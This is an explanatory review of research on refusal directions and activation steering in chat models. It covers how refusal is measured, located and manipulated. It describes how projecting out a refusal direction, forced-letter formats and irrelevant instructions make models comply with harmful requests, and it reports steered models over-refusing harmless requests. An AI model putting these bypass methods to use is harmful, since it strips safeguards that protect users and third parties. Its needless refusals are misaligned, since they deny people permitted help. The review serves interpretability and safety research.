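# The decision direction in language models: refusal, compliance and the side effects of steering

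## Refusal, activations and steering: the background

A chat model is a language model trained to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Anyone with access to the model's internal numbers can change how often it refuses by altering those numbers while it runs, without retraining it. Researchers call this steering. They also use it to change many other behaviours, including honesty, tone, topic and flattery.

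Steering one behaviour often changes others. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) gave 500 harmful instructions to Llama-2-Chat-13B, a chat model from Meta. The model complied with none of them without steering, and with none when steered towards sadness. When steered towards happiness, it complied with all 500, although the intervention was not aimed at refusal.

Anyone deploying a steered model to users would want to know beforehand which other behaviours will change, but few tools exist for predicting this, as Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) note in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*. Their own approach is geometric, and explaining it requires some terms.

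### The residual stream and the directions in it

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, or vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP then works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the two steps, in slightly simplified form, as

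x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x(next layer) = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The running total is called the residual stream, a term that later work on steering takes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Its value at a given layer and token is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token. Steering works because every layer adds to the same vector, so a change at one layer carries forward to all the later ones unless something cancels it.

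In GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019, the residual stream holds 1,600 numbers per token, so each activation is a point in a 1,600-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a line along which a point can move, and it is specified by a unit vector v (a vector of length 1). The dot product v·h gives how far an activation h lies along v, and is calculated by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the products. A subspace is everything one can reach by combining a few directions. For example, two directions that are not parallel span a plane, a two-dimensional subspace. Layers appear to communicate through small subspaces. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found earlier layers writing features into these subspaces and later layers reading the features out.

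The idea that concepts lie along directions is older than transformers. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace its popularity to word vectors from 2013, where the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". If this holds for other such pairs, there is a gender direction, and adding it to the vector for a masculine noun gives the vector for the feminine one. The early evidence was mixed. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on one test but fewer than 30% on a larger one.

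The idea also has some theoretical support. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) derives linear structure from a simple mathematical model of next-token prediction, which would make it a by-product of training rather than of any particular architecture. But Lee and colleagues point out that proofs of this kind cover only the final layer, whereas in experiments the clearest linear structure and the most effective steering appear in the middle of the network. Nobody has explained this difference. There are also clear counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle that no single direction can capture.

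The hypothesis survives only in its weak form, that some features lie along directions. Lee and colleagues object that nobody can refute this form, since any feature that doesn't lie along a direction can count as an exception. They want each claim to name the model, layer, feature and data. An experiment with a small transformer that learned the board game Othello shows why the choice of feature matters. Linear classifiers read "black or white" from the model's activations with only 62–75% accuracy, but "mine or yours" with 99%. Claims about refusal should be just as specific, because a refusal direction belongs to one model at one layer and depends partly on the prompts used to find it.

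A space of 1,600 dimensions has room for only 1,600 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably tracks far more features than that. It can fit them in if their directions are only nearly perpendicular. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the number of features can then grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if each one must remain linearly readable. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) describes the drawback as interference. Pushing an activation along one direction slightly shifts its reading along many others, so we should expect steering to have some side effects simply because the directions aren't fully perpendicular.

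### How a chat model comes to refuse

After its first round of training, a language model only continues text. Developers then fine-tune it, adjusting its weights so that it answers requests helpfully and refuses harmful ones. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, whose developers had used two broad methods. The developers of Qwen and Yi fine-tuned on example answers, while those of Gemma and Llama used preference optimisation, which pushes the weights towards whichever of several answers a rater preferred.

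Neither method specifies where in the network the model should choose between refusing and complying. Fine-tuning rewards an output, often one with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and the weights change in whatever way produces it. The prompt format gives researchers a place to look. A chat template wraps each request in fixed marker tokens, and the last of them come after the request and before the answer, when the model has processed the whole request but hasn't started its reply. Arditi and colleagues searched the activations at these tokens and found, in each of the 13 models, a single direction that controls refusal.

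### Two ways to steer

Most steering starts from a contrast vector, the difference between the activations of two matched prompts, one that elicits a behaviour and one that suppresses it. The subtraction removes whatever the two prompts share. Sharma and colleagues pair the same request with two different instructions, one to follow safety policies strictly and one to comply as fully as possible.

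Suppose a model had a residual stream of only two numbers. The prompt that elicits refusal gives the activation (5, 5) and its partner gives (2, 1). The contrast vector is (3, 4), its length is 5, and dividing by the length gives the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8). If a new prompt gives the activation h = (4, 2), the reading of h along v is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.

Activation addition adds a chosen multiple a of the vector:

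h' = h + a·v

With a = 5 the new activation is (4, 2) + (3, 4) = (7, 6), and the reading along v rises from 4 to 9. With a = −5 it is (1, −2), and the reading falls to −1.

Projecting out removes whatever part of the activation lies along v:

h' = h − (v·h)v

In this example, the subtraction gives (4, 2) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2), and the reading along v is now zero. Removing a whole subspace means subtracting the part along each of a set of mutually perpendicular unit vectors that span it.

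Adding a vector shifts every activation by the same amount, even on prompts unrelated to the behaviour, whereas projecting it out removes only the component that an activation already has along that vector. Arditi and colleagues add their vector at one layer but project it out at every layer, so that later layers cannot reintroduce it.

Neither the addition nor the projection changes the reading along a direction perpendicular to v. Along (−0.8, 0.6), for example, the reading is −2 before and after both operations. Readings along directions that are not perpendicular to v do change. If another behaviour depended only on the first coordinate, a direction about 53 degrees from v, the addition would raise its reading from 4 to 7 and the projection would lower it from 4 to 1.6. This change is a simple example of a side effect, and its size depends on the angle between the two directions.

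Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced this form of activation addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", scaled the difference and added it at one layer. The model then continued a hostile opening affectionately. When they added a vector for weddings at the best layer, GPT-2-XL mentioned weddings in over 90% of its continuations, compared with about 2% without the vector.

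Turner and colleagues also claim that their method preserves performance on unrelated tasks. They checked how well the steered model predicted sentences unrelated to weddings and how well it completed factual statements. These are good checks that the model still works, but they would not detect a change in what a chat model agrees to do, and GPT-2-XL was not a chat model. In their own results, steering OPT, another model from Meta, away from toxic language lowered its toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised its disfluency score from 8.9 to 13.8.

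### Why reading is not enough

Researchers can also use a direction to read activations without changing them. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from the activations. Probes often succeed, but their success alone does not show that the model relies on that property.

A probe's high score shows that information is present in a model's activations, but does not show whether anything downstream depends on it. Belinkov (2021) explains why in *Probing Classifiers*. Developers first train the model for its own task, and researchers later train the probe on frozen activations for a different task. In one study that Belinkov reviews, the training data made a property useless for the model's task, but a probe could still learn to predict it. In another, Elazar and colleagues projected out properties such as parts of speech, and found that removing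 a property that a probe predicts well does not always do much harm to the model's predictions.

By contrast, when Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to nudge a model's activations, the model handled verb agreement better. So a probe sometimes finds information the model uses, but you can't tell from the probe's accuracy whether it has. Finding out requires changing the activation and checking whether the output changes. Lee and colleagues' definition of a linear representation has separate conditions for whether a feature can be read and whether the model uses it, and the second requires an intervention.

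### Representation engineering

In October 2023, two months after Turner and colleagues' work, Zou and colleagues combined reading and steering under the name representation engineering. They contrasted it with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network through individual neurons and the circuits that connect them. They proposed starting instead with patterns of activity across the whole population of neurons, and studying concepts such as honesty or harm at that level. A 2025 survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, still divides the field into their two steps, reading and control.

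To read a concept from a model's activations, they give the model prompts that differ in that concept, record the activations, take differences between pairs, and find the direction along which those differences vary most. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough. Besides checking accuracy, they test whether strengthening or suppressing the direction changes behaviour, whether removing it does damage, and whether restoring it repairs the damage.

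Several methods of finding a direction for utility, meaning how good or bad a situation is for the person in it, have been compared in Llama-2-Chat-13B. Logistic regression, a standard kind of probe, gave the most accurate direction, but it was the worst for steering because adding or subtracting it had almost no effect on the model's output. The difference between the two class averages did well on every test.

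The main result concerned honesty. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, adding contrast vectors computed separately for each question raised the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 35.9% to 54.0%. Adding a single fixed vector raised it to 42.4%.

The more informative experiment on refusal used Vicuna-13B, another open chat model. Zou and colleagues derived a harmfulness direction from 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions, and it separated new examples with over 90% accuracy. They then added jailbreaks, wording designed to get past a model's refusals. One jailbreak succeeded about half the time and another in the vast majority of cases, but the direction's accuracy stayed above 90%. The model complied with requests that its activations still marked as harmful. The two sets of instructions came from different collections, so the direction may partly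 track their style. Even so, a readable sign of harm in the activations was not enough to make the model refuse.

Pushing the activations towards harmfulness raised the share of harmful requests that Vicuna refused under the stronger jailbreak from 16% to 81%. But it also lowered the share of harmless requests that the model answered with no jailbreak present, from 94% to 86%. A variant that pushed each activation further in the direction it already leaned did slightly better, with 83% of harmful requests refused and 88% of harmless ones answered.

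That loss is easy to predict if one knows that the steering was towards harmfulness. The happiness result is harder to predict. Zou and colleagues could cite psychological studies in which people in a good mood comply more readily, but they had no measurement on the model itself from which they could have predicted the result.

Sharma and colleagues propose that an intervention's effects spread further the smaller the angle between the subspace it acts on and the decision subspace, the few directions whose values correlate most with whether the model refuses or complies. In their account, the effects spread most to behaviours that share directions with the one the intervention was meant to change.

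## Choosing a measure of refusing or complying

To find directions that correlate with a model's decision, researchers need a number for that decision on each prompt. They can compare the probabilities of two labels, REFUSE and COMPLY, take the probability that the answer opens like a typical refusal, or have a judge score the whole answer. These measures can disagree, and steering can change one without changing another.

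### The decision margin

Sharma and colleagues ask the model to write REFUSE or COMPLY before anything else, and compare how likely each label is:

μ = log P(REFUSE) − log P(COMPLY)

This is the decision margin, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A positive margin means REFUSE is the more likely label, and a margin of zero means the two labels are equally likely. If a label has several tokens, log P is the sum of their log-probabilities.

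Each request comes in three versions. The first tells the model to comply, the second tells it to follow safety policies strictly, and the third just tells it to answer according to safety policies. All three include the question "Should you comply?" and ask for the label first and then one short sentence. The contrast vectors come from the first two versions. The margin comes from the third, because in the other two it would partly reflect what the prompt had told the model to do. The third version is more neutral than the others but not fully neutral, since ordinary users don't mention safety policies.

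We can't tell how many answers an intervention changed from the change in the margin unless we also know where the margin started. If the margin on some request is +10, REFUSE is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as COMPLY. An intervention that lowers the margin by 7 nats divides those odds by e⁷, or about 1,100. But the margin is still +3, so REFUSE is still about 20 times as likely as COMPLY, and the model will almost always write REFUSE. If the margin had started at +5, the same intervention would have lowered it to −2, making COMPLY about seven times as likely as REFUSE.

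The margin also doesn't measure how often the model writes something other than the two labels. It is 2.3 whether REFUSE and COMPLY have probabilities of 60% and 6% or 0.06% and 0.006%. In the second case the model nearly always writes something else, perhaps because steering has damaged its ability to follow the format. Anyone using the margin should also report the labels' combined probability.

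The margin is well suited to finding directions because it is continuous, so it shows shifts too small to change any answer. It also requires no sampling.

### Refusal openings

Measuring the probability of a typical refusal opening takes almost as little compute, and it works in ordinary conversation because the prompt doesn't have to ask for a label. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, use the first token of the answer. For Llama-3.1-8B the token is "I", as in "I cannot", and for Qwen3-8B it is "I" or "As". They checked this choice on about 66,000 answers to questions about hazardous subjects. "I" opened 99.5% of Llama's refusals and 1.7% of its other answers. Qwen's two tokens opened 94.4% of its refusals and 0.8% of its other answers.

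These figures overstate how well the measure identifies refusals. Qwen refused only 375 times in 29,344 answers. About 354 of those refusals opened with one of the two tokens, but so did about 232 (0.8%) of the other answers, so roughly four in ten of the answers this measure would flag were not refusals. For Llama, which refused about a tenth of the time, the share is closer to one in eight. The researchers had also identified the refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so some of the match between refusing and opening with "I" is automatic. A refusal in unusual words would have counted as an ordinary answer.

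Refusals with unusual wording may become more common. *Refuse without Refusal* describes safety training on the reasons for refusing, without the stock sentence that normally comes first. This reduced false refusals of harmless requests, with comparable safety. A model trained this way might decline without any of the familiar openings, so researchers have to recheck their list of openings for each model. Even with a good list, they can't detect an answer that opens with an apology and then gives the user what they asked for.

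### Judging whole answers

A judge, usually another language model, can catch such cases because it reads the whole answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) uses a judge called StrongREJECT, which scores each answer's compliance from 0 to 1. The score combines whether the model refused with how specific and convincing its answer was.

A low score doesn't always mean the model refused, because a vague or incompetent answer also scores low, even if the model was willing to help. In one of their steering experiments, Yamaguchi and colleagues also gave unfinished answers a score of 0, the same as a refusal. They did this to avoid exaggerating the effect of their intervention, which was meant to weaken refusal. If an intervention were meant to strengthen refusal, the same rule would exaggerate its effect by making a model that rambled until it ran out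 of space seem safer.

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) use Llama Guard 4 to decide whether an answer is harmful, and count every harmless answer to a harmful request as a refusal. They leave out fake refusals and ambiguous answers because they think a good model should either refuse clearly or answer helpfully. That is a reasonable goal for developers, but a measure of side effects also has to classify the muddled answers that steered models often give.

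Judges also make mistakes, and Yamaguchi and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single judge is a limitation. Even so, a judge's verdict on free answers is the closest of these measures to what a user would experience. The most sensible approach is to find directions with the margin, then use a judge to confirm that changes in the margin correspond to changes in real answers.

### Does a forced label measure the same decision?

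That confirmation is necessary because asking the model for a label might change its decision. Epifantsev and colleagues studied a similar problem using WMDP, a set of 3,668 four-choice questions that test hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In one version, the prompt listed the options and told the model to output only a letter. In the other, they removed the options, reworded the question where necessary and let the model answer freely. They sampled ten free answers to each question from Llama-3.1-8B and eight from Qwen3-8B.

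Llama refused some questions in most of its free-form answers. When it had to choose a letter, it almost never refused these questions, and it answered them correctly about as often as the questions it had never refused. Epifantsev and colleagues cite two studies that found similar effects. In one, which tested 14 models, multiple-choice questions with only harmful options led to more policy violations. In the other, changing the format moved safety scores by 5 to 20 percentage points.

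The next experiment showed that the instruction to reply with a letter was what suppressed refusal. It used 154 questions that Llama mostly refused in free answers but got right by letter. When the prompt listed the options without this instruction, the refusal token "I" had a probability of about 0.5. Adding the instruction lowered the probability to about 0.05, and three different wordings gave much the same result. Telling the model only that this was a multiple-choice question left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52.

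Some of this drop is trivial, since a model that obeys the instruction will begin with a letter rather than "I". But Llama's activations changed as well. At layer 11, Epifantsev and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between each activation and the refusal direction, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For questions that Llama mostly refused, the cosine was 0.11–0.12 in the free version and only 0.035–0.038 in the letter version, almost the same as the value of about 0.03 for harmless prompts. The same pattern was much weaker in Qwen and was based on few refusals.

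They also tried to bring refusal back by removing attention heads, the units that work in parallel within each layer. Removing the ten heads that contributed most to the choice of a letter raised the probability of Llama's refusal token from under 0.01 to about 0.05, whereas removing random heads from the same layers had little effect. This supports the idea that choosing a letter competes with refusing. But 0.05 is far below 0.5, so these heads explain only a small part of the suppression, and in Qwen removing them didn't bring refusal back at all.

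It is unclear how much of this applies to the decision margin. The letter experiment gave the model no option to refuse, whereas Sharma and colleagues offer REFUSE as one of two labels. Epifantsev and colleagues did not test a prompt with a refusal label. Having to give a label might still make the model less likely to refuse, and the reference to safety policies might make it more likely to refuse, so any error could go in either direction.

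An instruction can reduce refusal even if it doesn't restrict the answer to a letter. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, shows that adding neutral instructions to harmful requests makes models of several types and sizes refuse less often. In Qwen3-1.7B, the researchers computed directions for refusal, harm and instructions from differences between mean activations. These directions partly overlapped, and the geometry of refusal shifted when the prompt contained neutral instructions. A steering vector computed from prompts without neutral instructions could not restore refusal in prompts that had them, but vectors related to instructions and not to refusal could.

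This internal analysis covers only one small model, but it is directly relevant to the label method because "First write REFUSE or COMPLY" is itself an extra instruction. All the prompts that Sharma and colleagues use include this instruction, so the subtraction should remove much of its direct effect from their contrast vectors. The subtraction can't remove the difference between a prompt with a label and an ordinary conversation, so a direction found in one setting may work poorly in the other.

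Researchers can check this by sending the same requests without the label instruction, sampling several answers to each and having a judge score them. If the model refuses more often on requests with higher margins, the margin at least ranks the requests correctly. The practical dividing line is then the margin at which the model refuses half the time, which may be some distance from zero. Repeating the comparison with steering on is also useful, because steering could shift the label and the free answer by different amounts.

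### Where to read the score

A chat model that answers immediately has to determine its opening words by the end of the prompt. Sharma and colleagues therefore take the activation at the last prompt token and compute the margin from the label that would come next. The exact token can matter. Epifantsev and colleagues measured the angle to the refusal direction at the last prompt token in Qwen, but at the fifth from last in Llama.

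Reading a model's internal signals too early may pick up concern about a request but miss the decision. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) translates a medical model's internal signals into words while the model reads and answers unsafe clinical requests. The model refused 14 requests and complied with 6. While it was still reading, refusal language appeared in only 5 of the 14 refused cases. Once it began to answer, refusal language appeared in all 14 and in none of the other 6. Safety concerns were present in both groups. With only 20 cases, this is suggestive at best, but it favours looking for refusal at the start of the answer rather than while the model reads the request.

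Choosing a position is much harder in reasoning models, because they write thinking text before the answer and might settle on refusal before, during or after the thinking. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this in four open models with 1,946 harmful and borderline requests. They generated five thinking texts for each request and five answers for each thinking text. If the decision came before the thinking, whether the model refused shouldn't depend on which of the five texts it had written.

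In all four models, fixing the thinking text reduced the spread of scores for many requests, so the text did matter. For example, if half the thinking texts always led to a score of 0 and the other half always led to 1, the standard deviation would be 0.5 across all the answers but zero within each text. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the average standard deviation fell to 0.003, so the thinking text almost completely determined whether the model refused. On other requests the models refused every time. This doesn't prove that they had decided beforehand, since different lines of thought could lead to the same answer.

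To find the moment of decision, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut off thinking texts after each sentence and had the model continue ten times from each cut. They did this for 32 requests per model, chosen because the outcome depended heavily on the thinking text. The first sentence often settled the outcome in a small Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, while the outcome became fixed more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B. The reason for this difference is unclear because the models differ in both size and training.

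The first sentence could have a large effect on compliance. On one request about a crime, two openings that treated the request as something to figure out, in slightly different words, led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.18. A third opening, which noted that someone was asking, led to 0.00. Because the two similar openings scored so differently, these results don't establish that the model refuses when it thinks of the request as coming from another person.

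Even the end of the thinking text may be too early to measure refusal. Yin and colleagues trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it at every token. In reasoning models with poor safety training, the predicted probability of refusal rose during the thinking and stayed high, then fell sharply at the last few tokens, the fixed markers that close the thinking text. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. In the poorly trained models, a score taken halfway through the thinking would have wrongly predicted refusal for many prompts that received harmful answers.

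The high scores may not reflect an intention to refuse. The probe learned from refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to other conversations, so it may have learned to recognise harm. A model could recognise harm throughout its thinking without being about to refuse, much as Vicuna did in Zou and colleagues' jailbreak experiment. The drop in scores is harder to dismiss, because it didn't occur on harmless requests that ended with the same markers. Disabling 3% of the attention heads, chosen for lowering the refusal score, also brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%.

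Studies of other decisions disagree about when the model decides. *Why2Speak* (2026) examines decisions not to act. Probes a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning scored 0.64 to 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only the text did almost as well, at 0.631. At the end of the reasoning, the probe score rose to 0.976. By contrast, *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found that a probe could sometimes read a decision to call an external tool before the model had written any reasoning. Steering along the decision direction reversed between 7% and 79% of these decisions, depending on the model and the test.

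Neither result necessarily holds for refusal, so the position has to be chosen by experiment on the model being studied. *Why2Speak* also warns that activations at the end may contain information copied from the explanation the model has just written, so a probe there could be detecting that text.

For a reasoning model, the safest procedure is to sample several thinking texts for each request and compute the margin after the markers that close each one. The separate margins are worth keeping because their average can mislead. If half the thinking texts lead to a margin of +8 and half to −8, the average is zero, which would wrongly suggest that refusing and complying were closely balanced after each text.

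## Finding the direction that controls refusal

Once researchers can measure refusal, they can search for a direction that changes it, usually with difference-in-means. This method subtracts a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average activation on harmful ones. The resulting vector takes little compute to find and controls refusal well in many open chat models. But later studies have found many other directions that control refusal, so the phrase "the refusal direction" can be misleading.

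### Difference-in-means, step by step

Arditi and colleagues begin with 128 harmful requests from public safety tests and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They run the model on each request and record the residual stream at every layer, at each template token between the request and the answer. For token position i and layer l, the candidate vector is

r(i, l) = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

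Unlike the prompts behind a contrast vector, these requests aren't matched one to one, but the mean difference is the same however they are paired. Averaging cancels most details that vary within a set, such as the topic of one request, but keeps anything that consistently separates the two sets, including the model's tendency to refuse, the harmfulness of the requests and any difference in style. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their "refusal direction" might represent harm or danger rather than refusal, and later work finds a separate direction for harmfulness.

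Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five template tokens after the request, so this step gives 160 candidates. To choose one, Arditi and colleagues use 32 new harmful requests and 32 new harmless ones. They score each candidate by the log-odds that the answer opens with a typical refusal token:

log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the total probability of those tokens. They pick the vector that lowers this score most on harmful requests when they project it out. It must also meet three conditions. Adding it has to make the average score on harmless requests positive, and projecting it out must barely change the model's next-token probabilities on harmless requests. It must also come from the first 80% of the layers. Close to the output, a direction might simply correspond to the word "I", and removing it would block the word without affecting the decision.

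For Llama-3 8B, the selected direction came from layer 12, at the first of the five tokens. Projecting it out lowered the average score on harmful requests to −9.7, or odds of about 1 to 16,000 for a refusal opening. Adding it raised the average score on harmless requests to 7.7, or odds of about 2,200 to 1 in favour of a refusal opening. In Llama-3 70B, by contrast, the average score on harmless requests after adding the direction was only 0.126, slightly better than even odds. The best layer varied widely between models, from about a quarter of the way through Llama-2 70B to more than three-quarters of the way through Qwen 72B.

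### What one direction does in 13 models

Arditi and colleagues then ran two tests on new requests. They projected the direction out while each model answered 100 harmful requests, to test whether refusal requires it. They also added the direction while each model answered 100 harmless requests, to test whether it is enough to cause refusal. Both were true for all 13 models. Models that had refused nearly every harmful request now gave unsafe answers to many of them, and models that had answered harmless requests now refused them. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

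Some models don't strictly need the direction to refuse, though. On 159 harmful requests from another benchmark, HarmBench, Qwen 7B complied with 7% normally and 79% without the direction. Llama-2 7B complied with 80% without the direction, but only if the researchers also left out its default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. With that prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content, it complied with 23%. Across 12 system prompts, Llama-2's compliance without the direction averaged 30%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, whereas Qwen 7B's averaged 77%, with a standard deviation of 6. An instruction could therefore restore much of Llama-2's refusal even with the direction missing from every layer, so the model must have some other way of refusing.

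The effect on other abilities was small. On five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, accuracy fell by less than 1% on average. Qwen 7B was the main exception. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 48.1% to 41.8%. But accuracy on TruthfulQA fell in all 13 models, by between 1.0 and 5.9 percentage points.

When given a TruthfulQA question about why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, Llama-3 8B normally challenged the premise. With the direction projected out, it said there was no definitive proof, then listed reasons why governments might hide the truth. General benchmarks would miss a side effect like this. Rejecting a false premise and refusing a request are different behaviors, but they may share some internal mechanisms.

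Subtracting the refusal vector reduced refusal about as much as projecting it out, but did more damage on harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues measured how badly Llama-3 8B predicted its own normal answers to these requests, and the loss rose from 0.195 to 0.213 with projection and to 0.441 with subtraction. Activations on harmless requests are already low along this direction, so subtracting the full vector pushes them well outside their normal range.

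### Choosing a direction without a list of refusal phrases

The selection step above relies on knowing how a model's refusals begin. In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) compare activations instead. They compute the candidate vectors in the same way, then find the 10% of layers where harmful and harmless requests produce the least similar activations. At these layers, they measure how closely the activations for harmless requests resemble those for harmful ones after adding a candidate, and how closely the activations for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones after projecting it out. They add the two cosine similarities and choose the candidate with the highest total.

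Siu and colleagues describe the method as entirely independent of the model's outputs. This is slightly exaggerated because they also reject candidates that change the output probabilities too much on harmless requests, but they never have to recognise a refusal. Across eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the chosen directions generally worked about as well as those found by matching phrases, though occasionally worse.

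The approach is most useful when a model's answers give no contrast. Siu and colleagues added an instruction that made six models refuse everything, then tested the chosen directions without the instruction. When only the requests used for selection contained the instruction, the results hardly changed, and projecting out the chosen direction led Qwen2.5-72B to comply with 89% of harmful requests. But selection can't make up for a poor set of candidate directions. When the requests used to compute the means also contained the instruction, Qwen2.5-72B's compliance fell to 17%, although Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 63% to 84%.

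Siu and colleagues suggest that their method could reveal a model's real intentions when its answers hide them. Their experiment offers little support for this, because a model that was told to refuse everything isn't hiding its intentions when it refuses.

They also tried another way of removing a direction. Plain projection sets the reading along v to zero, but harmless requests may normally have some other reading. If m is the mean activation on harmless requests, the alternative sets the reading to its usual harmless value:

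h' = h − (v·h)v + (v·m)v

In the same experiment, when only the selection requests included the instruction, this raised compliance with harmful requests from 46% to 78% in Gemma-2-9B but lowered it from 89% to 57% in Qwen2.5-72B. The comparison is imperfect because the plain version acts at every layer and the alternative acts at only one. Even so, a direction that has little effect under one kind of projection may still play a role in the model's behavior.

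### Eleven kinds of refusal

All these directions come from harmful requests, but models also decline requests that are incomplete or that they can't fulfill. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, used difference-in-means to find directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These covered hate speech, help with crimes and questions that treat the model as human, as well as mistaken refusals of harmless requests.

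In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, or an angle of 53 to 66 degrees. A few pairs were almost perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to directions for refusals due to missing information or abilities.

Two random directions in such a large space would have a cosine near zero, but most of the 11 directions start from the same harmless average, and this alone makes them look similar. Suppose that two kinds of refusal are as far from each other as each is from the harmless average. The three averages then form an equilateral triangle, and the directions from the harmless average to the other two are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5. Cosines of about this size are therefore weak evidence of a shared refusal component, and the interventions are more informative.

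Joad and colleagues tested steering on 100 requests that called for refusal and 100 that called for an answer. The unsteered model had responded correctly to 50% of each group. At the strengths they report in full, adding any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the requests in each group. The directions seemed to act as a single control, making the model more likely to refuse whether or not it should.

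The results at lower steering strengths matter more, because a model that refuses almost everything looks the same whichever direction was used. At lower strengths, Joad and colleagues also found similar trade-offs between refusal and over-refusal, although directions from non-safety refusals took effect more gradually. One exception was the direction for incomplete questions, which left Qwen-7B refusing about half of each group, as it had before.

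The style of refusal did change, though a count of refusals would not show it. Steering along the direction for questions that treat the model as human led to refusals emphasizing that it was not a person. The direction for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, and several of the safety directions produced moral judgements or warnings about the law.

Projecting the directions out had less uniform effects. On a common set of requests that the models had refused, removing the direction for a single kind of refusal reversed 0% to 14% of refusals in Gemma and 14% to 39% in Llama-3 8B. Removing one direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds reversed 81% in Gemma and 70% in Llama-3 8B.

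A simple model could explain why adding almost any of the directions works while removing most of them doesn't. Suppose each direction is the sum of a shared part c and a part s specific to one kind of refusal, all of the same length and at right angles to one another. Adding any direction adds some of c, and a larger multiple adds more. But projecting out the direction for one kind of refusal only halves the component along c for a request of another kind. Projecting out the average of all 11 directions reduces that component to exactly zero, because averaging shrinks the specific parts relative to c. Real activations are messier, but the example shows how a poor estimate of a shared direction can be accurate enough for adding but too inaccurate for removing.

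The size of the effect is uncertain because some results are hard to reconcile. Joad and colleagues write that removing a safety direction made safety refusals collapse but left refusal rates of 0.3 to 0.5 for several other kinds of refusal. But on the common set, the main safety direction reversed only 14% of refusals in Llama and 2% in Gemma.

Better evidence of a shared part comes from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. For each kind of refusal, Joad and colleagues looked for entries that were active more often on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. Some entries appeared for many kinds of refusal and others for only one or a few. Steering with the average of the top ten entries again increased refusal and over-refusal together, and random entries had a much weaker effect.

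### How many dimensions does refusal need?

If different kinds of refusal have different directions, controlling all of them might require a subspace. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably both cause and suppress it. Control should improve as researchers add directions up to this number, then level off. An answer counts as a success only if the behaviour changed as intended and the text is still coherent.

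Wang and colleagues used three standard methods to build subspaces of one, two, three and five directions for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. One of the methods was principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For ordinary safety refusals, one direction was enough. Adding it caused refusal, projecting it out suppressed refusal, and extra directions helped little. Different methods produced different directions with similar effects, so more than one direction can control these refusals on its own.

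By contrast, even five dimensions were not enough to reliably control "refusal in general contexts", where the model declines a harmless question because the prompt has told it to refuse everything. In Llama, adding directions caused some refusals, though under one method using more than three helped little, and projecting them out had little effect. In Qwen, projecting them out reduced refusal, but with three or five directions the answers began to lose coherence. The subspace for safety refusals also did little to suppress refusals that came from the instruction. This resembles Llama-2's behaviour with its safety prompt, and suggests that refusing on instruction works at least partly through other directions.

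Five directions might still be enough to control refusal in general contexts if they were taken from a better position. Wang and colleagues found the safety directions from activations at the end of the request, before the model had answered. They found the general ones from activations at the end of a complete answer, where the model may be representing the refusal it has just written rather than the decision to refuse. They also projected out directions only in the middle third of the layers, whereas Arditi and colleagues did so in every layer. A fair comparison would take both kinds of direction from the same position, just before the answer starts.

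### Cones of refusal directions

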